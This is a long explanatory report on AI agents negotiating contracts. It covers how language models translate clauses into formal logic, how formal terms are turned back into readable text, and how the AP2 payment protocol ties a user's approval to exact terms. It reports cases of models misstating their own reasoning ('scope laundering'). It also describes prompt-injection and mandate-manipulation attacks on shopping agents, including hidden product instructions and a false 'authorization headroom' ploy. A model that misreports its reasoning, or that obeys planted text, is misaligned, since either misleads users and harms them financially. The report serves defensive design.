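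When Wang and colleagues relabelled the questions by strict logic, 89 answers changed from "supported" or "contradicted" to "open", and 18 changed the other way. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of the disagreements were about whether a statement was supported or open. Anyone who formalises a contract has to make the same decisions about what the text does not state.

### How well language models translate contracts

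Formal languages have existed for decades, but few companies have staff who can write contracts in them. Language models could remove this obstacle if their translations were reliable.

Wang and colleagues tested five models on 610 questions. The models either answered directly or first translated the clause and the statement into logic. A solver called Z3 can then settle the question. The clause supports the statement if no situation exists in which the clause holds and the statement is false:

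```
supported      if  clause AND NOT statement  is impossible
contradicted   if  clause AND statement      is impossible
open           otherwise
```

The researchers ran the solver on each translation. Separately, they asked the same model to work from its translation and give the solver's result.

| Model | Answered directly | Gave the solver's result itself | Solver actually run |
|---|---|---|---|
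| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

These are the shares of correct answers. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%.

For every model, the solver's actual answer was correct less often than the answer the model said the solver would find. The models often reached the expected answer from the English text and presented it as the result of formal reasoning, although their translation didn't support it. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% after excluding invalid inputs.

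This matters for an agreement record because the invoicing software will run the translation, not the model's explanation of it. Suppose a model translates the flour contract but leaves out the 400 kg minimum. If asked what the bakery owes for a 100 kg month, the model could still answer $225, because it read the minimum in the English text. A tester who checked only the model's answers would approve the translation, and the software would then bill $90.

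Some of the solver's failures came from broken code. Even after three attempts at repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations and 28.7% of Llama's were unusable, compared with none of Claude's. Other translations ran but contained invented terms. When translating a clause about returning materials on request, for example, one model added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the agreement.

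The paper's figures for Claude with the solver are inconsistent. The breakdown of errors adds up to 12.0% of the questions, but the reported accuracy of 74.5% implies errors on 25.5%. If the breakdown is right, running the solver was more accurate than asking Claude for the result. The evidence of scope laundering doesn't depend on this comparison.

### Whole contracts and running code

Answering questions about single clauses is easier than translating a whole contract. In *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models*, Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues (2025) had four models each turn five contracts into programs. With help from two lawyers, they mapped every sequence of events that each contract allowed and checked how many of these sequences the 20 programs reproduced.

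| Contract | Obligations | Powers | Share of sequences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 3 | 0 | 100% for all models |
| Pizza delivery | 3 | 2 | 33% to 67% |
| Meat sale | 3 | 3 | 24% for all models |
| Digital currency terms | 0 | 7 | 0% to 50% |
| Energy trading | 3 | 3 | 0% to 4% |

All the programs were valid code, so a check that they compile would have missed these failures. The models handled the contract with no powers perfectly and did worse on all the others. Three of the four models, for example, left out the currency issuer's right to pause the system. Five contracts are too few to prove that powers cause the difficulty, but the flour contract may be at risk too, because raising the price and stopping the renewal are both powers. Programs can also allow more than the contract does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shipping program reproduced every sequence in the contract, but 61%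 of the sequences it allowed were not in the contract.

These models date from 2024. In *On LLM-Assisted Generation of Smart Contracts from Business Processes*, Stiehle, Weytjens and Weber (2025) tested newer ones on an easier task. The models worked from 165 diagrams that already set out the steps of a business process, which left much less room for interpretation than a contract's legal prose does. The researchers ran each program on sequences that it should accept and others that it should reject. The models still made mistakes. On a measure where 1 is perfect, Grok 3 scored 0.918, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.862, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.399.

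Stiehle and colleagues argue that even 98% would be too low for programs on a blockchain, where errors are hard to reverse and attackers look for them. Errors in a supplier's invoicing system are easier to correct, since the bakery can dispute a wrong bill. Ordinary rule-based software can turn such diagrams into code without a language model, and it applies the same rules every time. So once a contract is in a formal language, a company has little reason to let a model write the program that carries it out.

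The largest study is *SmartEval* (2026), by Goel, Capponi and colleagues. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, write 9,000 programs from short descriptions. Among the 2,398 weaker programs, the most common fault was missing logic (35.3%), followed by errors in moving from one state to another (23.4%). Programs averaged 87.2 out of 100 for the simplest descriptions and 71.8 for the most complex.

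The scores are a weak guide to correctness. A language model assigned them, and nobody tested how the programs behaved when run. The generated programs also scored 8.29 points higher than programs written by experts. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the generating model's literal approach. It copied every name and condition in the description, while the experts reorganised the logic to make it more efficient.

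The best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than any in these studies and would probably make fewer mistakes, but the kinds of mistake are likely to change less than their frequency. Missing terms are the main fault in SmartEval, as in most studies of legal summaries, and they are hard to notice in code that runs without errors.

### Keeping mistranslations out of the record

The safest translation is one that people have already checked. *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025) describes a method in which experts convert a contract template into Symboleo by hand. Users then adapt the template in a restricted form of English, which software translates. So far this works only for certain types of contract. Supply agreements are a promising case because many differ mainly in their numbers. The bakery's and the mill's agents could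 negotiate the price, quantities and dates in a template that both companies' lawyers had approved, and only an unusual clause would need a new translation.

For a new clause, the two agents can each write a formal version, much as Lewis and colleagues had each agent state the deal separately. A solver can then search for a case in which the versions produce different bills. If the bakery's agent wrote simple 5% increases and the mill's wrote compound ones, the bills would match until the end of June. In July, after two full increases, 500 kg would cost $495.00 under the simple version and $496.13 under the compound one. The agents would have to settle the difference before signing.

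This comparison can't catch an error that both versions share. Two agents running on the same model may well misread a clause in the same way, and using different models may not prevent this. All four models in Wijayakoon and colleagues' study reproduced the same small share of the meat sale contract. Another useful check is to translate the formal version back into words and compare it with the original.

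The solver can also show where a contract depends on something unstated. Wang and colleagues suggest having it find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an open question, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the flour contract, one open question is what the bakery will pay per kilo in January 2028 if the contract renews. The record doesn't specify whether the price in force at renewal carries over or returns to $0.90. If the mill has made all three increases, the answer changes the monthly bill for 500 kg by about $71. The companies can settle the question now by adding one line to the contract.

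## Turning the formal agreement into readable text

The state machine and billing formula for the flour contract let both companies' software calculate the same bill, but few bakery owners could read them. Something has to turn them back into words. Software can fill blanks in fixed sentences, it can build sentences from a grammar, or it can pass the agreement record to a language model and let the model write. The minimum purchase might come out like this:

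| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Fixed template | In any month when the bakery buys less than 400 kg, it pays half price on the difference. |
| Grammar | minimum : if monthly purchase less than 400 kg , bakery is required to pay half price on difference |
| Language model | Try to order at least 400 kg a month, or you may pay a little extra. |

The model's sentence is the friendliest but the least accurate. It presents a duty as advice and obscures a charge that, at the starting price, reaches $180 in a month when the bakery buys nothing. A good model would usually do better, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

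### Filling blanks in fixed sentences

The Accord Project, which makes open-source tools for contracts that software can run, builds each template from three parts. The text is ordinary legal wording with marked blanks. The data model lists the blanks and the type of value each one accepts, such as a date or a whole number. The logic is code that does the calculations. Software fills the blanks from the agreement record, so the same data always produces the same text.

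The Accord Project's *Hello World Template* shows one command that drafts text from data and another that converts the text back into data. If someone adds a stray word to the fixed wording, the second command stops with an error.

Reading the text back can expose mistakes. In *CiceroMark Overview*, a guide to the project's contract format, a sample loan of 100,000 appears in the drafted text as 10,000, probably because someone mistyped it. Reading that text back would return 10,000, which wouldn't match the original data. But the command ignores any figure that the template calculates. In the same guide, replacing a monthly payment of 870 with the words "anything else here" doesn't change the result. A wrong maximum cost in a rendering of the flour contract could go undetected in the same way, so software also has to recalculate such figures.

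A template puts the right value in the right blank, but the fixed words around it can still contradict the code. The Accord Project's sample delivery clause gives a customer 10 "Business Days" to inspect goods, while the sample code adds 10 calendar days to the delivery date. The text would allow a customer to reject the goods on the twelfth day, but the code would treat that rejection as late.

A missing unit can also cause errors. A sample loan in the Accord Project's *Preliminaries* is for £100,000 at 2.5%, with "a loan term of 15" and monthly payments of £667, which is correct if the term is 15 years. The Accord Project's *AI & Agent Workflows*, written for people who want AI agents to use the templates, has the same sentence, but its code counts the term in months and would set the monthly payment for the same loan at about £6,778. Type checking doesn't catch the problem because both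 versions accept any whole number.

According to the Accord Project's *TemplateMark*, dates appear with the month first unless the template specifies otherwise. The flour contract's notice date of 1 November 2027 would appear as 11/01/2027, which is correct but which many readers outside the United States would read as 11 January. Writing the month as a word prevents this misreading. Some blanks also accept any text in quotation marks, so an agent can insert a phrase that no lawyer has checked.

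A template is as readable as its author makes it. The main drawback is that someone has to write and check a sentence for every kind of clause. If the agents add an exception for months when the mill can't deliver, and the template has no sentence for it, the software should produce no text at all rather than leave the exception out.

Language models can reduce this work without writing the final text. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had models write and test a program that turns facts into sentences. The finished program ran without any model. Six specialists checked 100 of its texts and found no invented facts. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote from the same data, they found serious inventions in 5% of its texts and minor ones in 7%. Each method left something out in 6% of its texts. Two engineers then corrected the program's omissions, almost all within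 five minutes each. Such a correction fixes every later text, but until someone makes it, every text has the same fault. Some of the programs built this way also failed on data with an unfamiliar date format.

### Building sentences from a grammar

A grammar stores smaller pieces than a template does, so it can express combinations of terms that nobody wrote out in advance. Its output is a controlled natural language, a restricted form of English in which each sentence translates into exactly one formal statement. Grammatical Framework, a programming language for writing such grammars, separates a statement's structure from its wording. One rule might define an obligation as a party plus an action, and its English version would put "is required to" between them. Software can also apply the rules in reverse to recover the structure from the sentence.

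*A CNL for Contract-Oriented Diagrams* (Camilleri, Paganelli and Schneider, 2014) applies this to contracts. The formal contract consists of boxes, each containing a party, an action, any conditions or time limits, and what follows if the party fails to comply. Obligations are written as "is required to", permissions as "may" and prohibitions as "mustn't". The type of box determines the wording, so translation into English can't weaken a duty. The text also keeps every condition and label, so software can convert it back without loss, which is the strongest guarantee of the three methods.

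This text is also the hardest to read. In Camilleri and colleagues' example of a coffee machine, the rule that a customer must choose a drink within 30 seconds of paying begins "when clock t_payRight less than 30 client is required". They rated the language at the top of a five-point scale for precision but only 2 to 3 for naturalness, which they called their greatest concern. They suggest hiding the labels and collapsing long lists. *A Web-Based Tool for Analysing Normative Documents in English* (2017) describes a later tool that still put a label before each clause.

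Fluency has improved since then, at least in mathematics. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) uses Grammatical Framework to turn formal theorems into text such as "Let a and c be integers. Assume that a and c are odd." Ranta still considers fluency a research problem, and contracts are less uniform than theorems.

Ranta also gives a good reason to accept somewhat stiff wording in rule-based explanations. Software can't check that a formal translation matches the original text, because ordinary language has no formal definition, so a person has to compare the two. If a second model explains the formal version to that person, its errors may hide the first model's errors. A rule-based explanation at least describes what the system has stored.

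A grammar can fail when the phrases people enter are ambiguous. *Towards CNL-based verbalization of computational contracts* (Listenmaa, Hanafiah and colleagues, 2021) describes a grammar for the contract language L4. Under this grammar, the phrase "involves sharing fees with unauthorized persons" had five possible structures, so the drafter has to choose the right one. The drafter would also have to clarify "flour or bran delivered on Tuesdays", since "on Tuesdays" might apply only to the bran. By default, L4 produces natural but potentially imprecise English, with a bracketed version as an option. Generating a complete document was still future work in 2021. According to the L4 documentation's *Conceptual FAQ*, lawyers still review the generated English.

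### Letting a language model write

A language model needs no templates or grammar. Given the agreement record and a request for a plain account, it can attempt any clause in any style, but there is some chance that what it writes will be inaccurate.

Language models are now likely to turn short inputs into accurate text. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had nine open-weight models turn lists of one to nine facts into sentences. Another model scored how faithful the sentences were, from 1 to 5. The three best models averaged between 4.90 and 4.96, and the worst, a very small one, averaged 3.49. Scores generally fell as the lists got longer, which is a bad sign for contracts. The scoring model's marks were also 0.16 to 0.35 higher than people's on a sample that both had scored.

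Some of the input facts were deliberately false, to test whether models would replace them with what they had learned in training. Given an input that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date, despite instructions to keep every value. Such replacements were rare, and false facts lowered the average score by only 0.05. In a contract, though, the terms most vulnerable to this kind of correction are the unusual ones, which a reader can't guess.

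Asking for simpler language may make the text less accurate. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 model-written summaries of clinical trial records from 1 to 3. The summaries did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, and those written for patients tended to score lower. The difference was small and only one person did the scoring, but such an effect is plausible because plain-language writing requires more paraphrase and inference.

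Published accuracy scores may not cover omissions. The marking scheme in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) penalizes statements that mislead without being strictly false, but it doesn't count omissions as errors.

### Using a model only for order and style

A mixed method is meant to combine the accuracy of fixed code with the fluency of a language model. Code produces every number, date and duty as a locked phrase. The model arranges the phrases and adds connecting words, and code then checks that each phrase appears unchanged.

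Locking does protect the phrases themselves. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, asked Gemma 4 31B to reword 80 passages while keeping one sentence in each exactly as it was, and all 80 rewrites passed an automatic check for that sentence. But in a review of 24 rewrites, 20 had a possible change of meaning elsewhere, although the model was told to keep every fact and qualification.

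Suppose the locked phrases for the flour contract include "the mill may raise the price by up to 5%" and "unless you give notice by 1 November 2027". A model could damage the meaning without touching either:

| Smoothed sentence | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| If wheat becomes more expensive, the mill may raise the price by up to 5%. | adds a condition that the contract doesn't contain |
| The mill may raise the price by up to 5% unless you give notice by 1 November 2027. | attaches the notice date to the wrong term |

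A second model asked to check the result can miss changes in meaning. Kaliutau changed the meaning of each passage by replacing one word, such as "roughly" with "exactly", and asked four models whether the new version preserved the original meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only that word had changed, and 60 of 77 when the surrounding text had also been reworded. It approved one passage despite noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

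A short checklist of things to compare, such as frequency, certainty and scope, reduced DeepSeek's false approvals to 1 of 78. Gemma still wrongly approved 19 of 80. The checklist adds so little work that it can be used everywhere, but Kaliutau didn't test how many good rewrites it would reject.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites research in which the framing and order of model-written text changed what people bought. Code should therefore set the order, starting with the terms that could cost the principal most. This leaves the model little to do in a short contract, so plain templates are better for the flour contract. The mixed method is more useful for a long contract, where dozens of template sentences in a row would be tiring to read.

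### Working out the consequences

Even when a rendering translates every field correctly, the reader may still have to do arithmetic. For instance, no single field contains the $2,160 that missing a notice date can cost.

Legalese's *Regulative rules*, a design note for L4, lists questions that people ask about rules. They include what situation they are in, what they must do next, how much time they have, and what happens if they choose differently. For the bakery's owner, the most useful answers are these:

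| Question | Answer | Terms used |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most that 2027 could cost? | $5,818.67 for 6,000 kg, before any late charges | quantity, price, increases |
| What is the last day to stop the renewal? | Monday 1 November 2027 | renewal |
| What if neither side gives notice and I buy nothing in 2028? | you owe at least $2,160 | renewal, price, minimum purchase |
| What if neither side gives notice and I keep buying 500 kg a month? | 2028 could cost up to $7,072.63, before any late charges | quantity, price, increases, renewal |

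The last answer assumes that the price in force carries over into 2028 and that the mill keeps making full increases. If the price returned to $0.90 in January, the maximum would again be $5,818.67. A rendering has to state such assumptions. It also has to exclude late charges from any maximum, because they keep growing until the bakery pays.

Fixed code should calculate these answers from the formal contract, because Wang and colleagues found that language models don't reliably apply even a correct formal version of a clause. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) propose having a model translate a legal text once into a fixed structure, from which ordinary code works out the results. Templates can also include calculations. An example in the Accord Project's *Ergo Expressions* works out a lease's expiry date from its signing date and length, then inserts the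 date into the text.

Deadlines need particular care because many contracts set a notice period instead of a date. If the flour contract required 60 days' notice before 31 December 2027, the last day would be 1 November. If it required 60 business days, the last day would be 8 October, or earlier after allowing for public holidays. Code that confused the two, as in the Accord Project's delivery clause, would show the owner a date at least 24 days too late. Watt, Goodenough and Wong, in *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, rewrote Flood and Goodenough's loan agreement in L4 with exact timing for events, the kind of detail these calculations require.

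The formal contract must also define what happens if nobody acts. In L4, a rule can have one branch for when a party acts and another for when the deadline passes. If the drafter omits the second branch, L4 treats a missed duty as a breach but attaches no consequence to an unused permission. The right to stop the renewal is a permission, so if the drafter forgot its second branch, missing the 1 November deadline would have no effect under the contract, and any text generated from it would repeat the mistake. Software can prevent this by requiring an explicit consequence for every deadline.

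### The flour contract in about 100 words

The bakery's agent reported:

> 500 kg of flour a month at $0.90, for one year.

Templates and computed figures can produce this instead:

> You are buying 500 kg of flour a month from 1 January to 31 December 2027. The price starts at $0.90 per kg, and the mill may raise it by up to 5% on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. The year's flour will cost at most $5,818.67. If neither side gives notice by 1 November 2027, the contract renews for 12 months and costs you at least $2,160, even if you buy nothing. In any month when you buy less than 400 kg, you pay half price on the difference. Payments more than 14 days late cost an extra 1.5% a month.

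The longer version takes about half a minute to read. Unlike the agent's report, it is faithful to the agreement, and writing it does not require a language model.

However, it can't repair the record, which still doesn't state when payments are due. The software could add a line pointing out the gap, which would be a good reason to produce the rendering before the agents accept the contract.

### Layers and links

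Longer contracts need a short top layer with the full terms beneath it. The top layer should state what the principal gets, the most it could cost, any deadline for them to act, and what happens if they do nothing. It should also include every other term involving more than the sum the principal set in the mandate, and say how many terms appear only in the full terms below.

For the flour contract, the top layer could be the first two paragraphs of the rendering, followed by "Two more charges apply, for small orders and late payment." If the bakery closes every August, the minimum purchase should go in the top layer too.

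Each sentence should link to the clauses behind it. The labels that make Camilleri and colleagues' text awkward would work well as hidden links. A computed figure needs several links, so the $2,160 would link to the renewal, the price and the minimum purchase. Software can then list any clause that no sentence links to, which makes forgotten terms easy to find. A link doesn't prove that the sentence matches the clause, but it shows a reader where to check. Links can also lead to the code that produced the text. The engineers in Lango and Dušek's study took about ten seconds on average to find the line responsible for a given word.

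Readers can also use a formal contract to answer questions that the top layer doesn't cover. *An NLG pipeline for a legal expert system* (Listenmaa, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes how one piece of L4 code can become a statement, a condition, an interview question or an answer. For example, an owner who asked on 15 October 2027 whether they could still stop the renewal could learn that they had 17 days left.

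By 2 November that answer would be wrong, and so would a saved copy of the rendering that still listed giving notice as an option for the owner. Each rendering should therefore carry a date, and the software should produce a new rendering whenever the contract changes state. If nobody gave notice, the new version would start by stating that the contract now runs until 31 December 2028.

### Renderings in several languages

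The Russian and Indian companies whose agents traded a chemical reagent in November 2026 might each want the terms in their own language. Grammars are well suited to producing these versions. Ranta produces English, French, German and Swedish versions of a theorem from one formal source, and Grammatical Framework's library covers the basic grammar of about 40 languages, including details such as French adjective endings. According to the Accord Project's draft specification, *Overview*, one template can also support several languages, but someone must write and vet the wording for each.

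Language models need less preparation, but the quality of their text depends on the language. In Kochelka and colleagues' tests, the large models averaged 4.97 for faithfulness in English and 4.85 in Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. The small models' average fell from 4.70 to 1.43. A company that uses a small model should test it in every language its customers read.

Legal vocabulary is a problem for grammars too. Listenmaa and colleagues warn that translating "sole proprietor" word by word would give "lonely proprietor" in many languages, so each language needs its own list of legal terms. Number formats can also mislead. A German text would normally give the October price of $1.042 as 1,042, which an American might read as more than a thousand dollars.

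Software should generate each language version directly from the agreement record, since translating the English version would carry over any errors in it. If two versions differ, people can check the record to see which is right. Companies that have made the prose binding can't rely on the record this way, so their contract needs to name the language that prevails.

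## Showing the terms and tying approval to them

A faithful rendering of the flour contract protects the bakery only if the bakery signs that same contract. Suppose the owner reads the 100-word version and taps "approve", but the software signs a record in which the notice date is 1 September instead of 1 November. The owner is then bound by terms they never read. An agent could cause this by accident, for instance by sending an older draft for signature, and a dishonest supplier or an intruder could cause it deliberately.

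### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures are the standard solution to part of this problem. A signature is a number calculated with a secret key from the contract's hash, the kind of fingerprint that the Legal Context Protocol uses. Changing one digit of the notice date produces a completely different hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact version of the contract.

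A digital signature doesn't show that anyone read the contract. The device that calculates the signature can also display one document and sign another. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen discussed this problem in their 1998 paper "What you see is what you sign?". The phrase now names the principle that a device should sign exactly what it has shown to the person approving it.

The principle also rules out text that can change after signing. A word-processor file can contain a field that shows today's date, so its appearance changes while the file and its signature stay the same. A rendering of the flour contract would have the same fault if it fetched the current price from a website each time someone opened it.

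For the flour contract, the bakery's device could sign a short approval record:

```
agreement    hash of the flour contract's data
text shown   hash of the exact rendering on the screen
template     version that produced the rendering
approved     by the owner, 1 December 2026, 10:15
```

The second line matters because a template can contain a mistake. Suppose the screen showed "up to 5% a year" but the contract allows 5% a quarter. The bakery can later prove what its owner read if it kept a copy of the text.

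### AP2's first version

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, applies these ideas to purchases by AI agents. In AP2, a "mandate" is any signed authorisation, including approval of a single finished purchase.

In the first version of AP2, a user signed an "intent mandate" when they wanted an agent to buy something later. The shopping agent wrote the mandate and included its own understanding of the request in ordinary language. The user confirmed this description, and the merchant also received it.

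In one sample message from AP2, the description is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The mandate requires the shoes to be refundable and has an expiry time, but it names no merchant or product and sets no maximum price. Somebody's software has to decide which shoes are cool, and a $900 pair would pass every check that ordinary code could make.

Google instructed the model in its sample shopping agent to leave the user's price guidance out of the mandate and use it only to choose which products to recommend, according to the instructions Chiao reproduces on a technical blog. This makes some sense, since the merchant would see the mandate and could learn the user's budget. But the same model also presented the summary for the user to confirm, so if it had misunderstood the request, the summary could repeat the mistake. The damage was limited because the first version fully supported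 only purchases in which the user also approved the final cart.

### A screen that no language model controls

Google released version 0.2 in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for working to replace passwords. PYMNTS reported that the alliance's payments group will also draw on Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard framework.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent still assembles the mandate, but it can't collect the user's approval itself. It has to pass the mandate to a trusted surface, a screen or device run by fixed code, which shows the user the contents and obtains their signature. The merchant and the payment companies may use language models in their parts of the process, but the trusted surface may not.

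AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the reason for this rule. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text, such as a sentence hidden in a product description, changes what an agent does. They therefore treat every agent, including the user's own, as a possible attacker. In the PRESENT experiment, fixed code provided a simple version of this safeguard by attaching the real proposal to each approval request.

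A trusted surface can be a bank's app, a digital wallet, a browser or a fixed part of the shopping agent's own app. In the last case, the agent's provider may sign on the user's behalf with its own key. Users then don't need to obtain a digital credential, but one company is responsible for both the agent and the proof of approval. If the bakery later claimed against the provider because the agent had misled it, the bakery's best evidence would come from the provider itself.

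Fixed code can also show the wrong terms. The AP2 documentation defines the maximum in a price limit as a whole number of cents, and one sample mandate correctly uses 20000 for $200. But the example beside the definition uses 100.50, which software following the definition would read as about one dollar. The documentation gives no unit for an overall budget. If a trusted surface showed a budget of 1000 as $10 and a payment company enforced it as $1,000, the user would have signed for a hundred times the amount on the screen.

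Another example in the documentation shows how the text and the mandate could differ. An agent asks a digital wallet to approve the purchase of a pet rabbit for $150. The request contains one block of data for the confirmation screen, with the item and price, and a separate block with the mandates to sign. The two agree in the example, but the agent supplies both. A wallet that displayed the first block without comparing it with the second would show the user whatever the agent had written. It would be safer for the wallet to generate the text from the mandates.

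### Approving an exact purchase

When the user is present, they approve a finished purchase. AP2 leaves the contents of a checkout to the merchant and the shopping standard it uses, so in principle the mill could put the whole flour contract in one. The process would then work like this:

1. The mill's software signs a checkout containing the contract.
2. The bakery's agent puts the hash of that checkout into two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the first month's payment of $450.
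3. The trusted surface shows the contents of both mandates to the owner, confirms the owner's identity and signs them.
4. The mill checks that the hash matches the checkout it signed, and the payment companies check that the payment belongs to the same checkout.

If the agent substituted a different contract after step 3, the hashes would no longer match and the mill would have to reject the purchase. The mill can't change its terms without being detected either, because its signature is on the original. The *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which adds AP2 to a shopping standard called the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), calls the result a "cryptographically bound agreement".

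The weak point is step 3. AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the mandate's contents but leaves the wording and layout to whoever builds the surface. If it showed "Flour, $450" in large type and put the other terms behind a link, an owner could give a valid signature without knowing about the renewal. The trusted surface, or code that it can check, therefore has to produce the faithful rendering, including the templates and computed consequences.

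### Approving limits in advance

Many people will want their agent to act while they are busy or asleep. In this case, the user signs an open mandate, which sets limits and names the key of the agent allowed to use it. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies receive both mandates and check that the purchase is within the limits.

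The worked example in the AP2 documentation is the purchase of a pair of gold trainers in women's size 9. The open mandate allows one pair, from one merchant, for up to $200, and expires after an hour. The agent buys the shoes for $199. The merchant's checkout also promises 30-day returns, but AP2 has no built-in limit for return policies, so the purchase would have passed the same checks if the merchant had allowed no returns.

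This gap would be larger for the flour contract, as the built-in limits cover only some of what its owner might want to control:

| What the owner wants | AP2's built-in limit | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only the mill | allowed payees | the mill |
| No monthly payment above the most that 500 kg can cost | amount range | up to $520.93 |
| One year of monthly payments | recurrence | monthly, 12 times |
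| No more than the contract's maximum for the year | budget | $5,818.67 |
| No automatic renewal | none | |
| No minimum purchase | none | |

These settings limit what the agent may pay but not what it may agree to, so they would stop a thirteenth payment in January 2028 but not the renewal. The bakery would still owe the mill at least $2,160 for the year, and it could owe late charges too because the automatic payments had stopped.

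AP2 lets developers define new types of limit, each with a name, a data format and a rule for checking it. One for renewal might look like this:

```
name    no_automatic_renewal
reads   the renewal term in the checkout
passes  if there is no renewal term
```

If the mill's software didn't recognise this limit, it would have to treat the check as failed. The mill could then ask the owner to approve the exact contract. This default is sensible because an unfamiliar limit is more likely to interrupt a purchase than to be ignored.

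However, AP2 has the merchant verify the limits on what the agent may buy. This creates a conflict of interest, because the mill would decide whether its own contract met the bakery's conditions. The payment companies check the payment limits and, to protect privacy, normally don't see the rest of the contract. An arbitrator could repeat the mill's check later, but the bakery would do better to have its own fixed code run the check before its agent signs. In Liu's tests, similar code prevented nearly all unauthorised deals.

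### What the signatures prove in a dispute

If the bakery and the mill disagree in 2028, either can produce the signed checkout, the mandates and the receipts. An arbitrator can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the documents belong together. These records prove what someone signed, but they prove what the owner saw only if the trusted surface displayed it correctly. AP2's claim that the records can serve as evidence of what the user and every other participant saw is therefore too strong for the user.

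| Question | Can the signed records answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which terms did the mill offer? | yes |
| Did someone approve those terms with the right key? | yes |
| Did the agent stay within the signed limits? | yes, for limits that AP2 can express |
| What words did the owner read? | only if the surface also recorded the text |
| Did the mandate match what the owner had asked for? | no |
| Did the agent pass over a better offer? | no |

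AP2 places the fifth question, how an agent turns a user's wishes into a mandate, outside its scope. If the user says "no long commitments" and the agent produces a mandate that permits renewal, every later check can still succeed, and the signed evidence may count against the user. The first version of AP2 included a guide to common disputes. In one of them, an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart anyway. The key evidence is the user's signature on the wrong item, although the legal effect of an approval depends on the rules that govern the contract.

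AP2 also doesn't cover delegation between agents. A bakery might have a general assistant that hands flour purchases to a specialist buying agent. Since an open mandate names one agent's key, the specialist couldn't use a mandate issued to the assistant. The assistant could sign what the specialist negotiated, but the records would show only the assistant's signature, so an arbitrator couldn't tell from them which agent had made a mistake.

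Banks may soon ask for this kind of evidence. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip card specifications, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. It would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Attacks that leave every signature valid

Security researchers have mostly attacked the stage before signing, because misleading an agent is much easier than forging a signature. For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes and hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first. The agent ranked it first in all 10 runs, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the user's requirements.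 Without the hidden text, no irrelevant product came first in 10 runs.

In a second attack, a malicious user persuaded the system to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 runs. These were small tests of one model that is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The attacks still show why a signature can't help here, since a shopper who approved the top-ranked shoes would see exactly what they were signing but couldn't know why the agent had recommended those shoes.

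Version 0.2 got a much more thorough examination from Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol. One of their demonstrations starts with a user who wants a camera for no more than $50 and authorises the agent to buy it later. It works as follows:

1. An update to the agent's instructions weakens a rule, so that a component meant to flag any departure from the user's request now accepts departures that seem justified.
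2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "authorization headroom".
3. The merchant's quotation tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and no payee, so the agent writes a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The trusted surface shows both facts and presents them as headroom for the checkout. The user sees no warning and approves.
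5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

The trusted surface hid nothing in this attack, so it satisfied "what you see is what you sign", but the user accepted a false explanation for the higher figure. A mill could try the same thing by telling the bakery's agent that its payment system requires every contract to permit renewal.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the surface show the exact maximum, state plainly when there is no restriction on the payee, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit. It should then sign only the data it has displayed. For the comparison to work, the surface has to get the $50 limit directly from the user, because a misled agent could report it as $80.

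The catalogue also includes cases where the display differs from the signed data. The summary can omit or alter a signed field, software can change the cart between review and signing, or an attacker can cover the real approval screen with a fake one. None of these is among the eight high-risk threats, but the ratings are estimates of severity and don't measure how often such attacks would succeed.

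Other attacks target the protocol itself. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) examined ways to reuse a mandate in the protocol's first version, and version 0.2 added defences against this. Aviv and colleagues found that an attacker could still bypass those defences by directing an agent to a web address that looked almost identical to the official one, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. An agent that didn't compare the addresses exactly would fall back to the older version without telling anyone. They ran all their demonstrations on a test system they had built, because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine.

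### Blind signing and the Bybit theft

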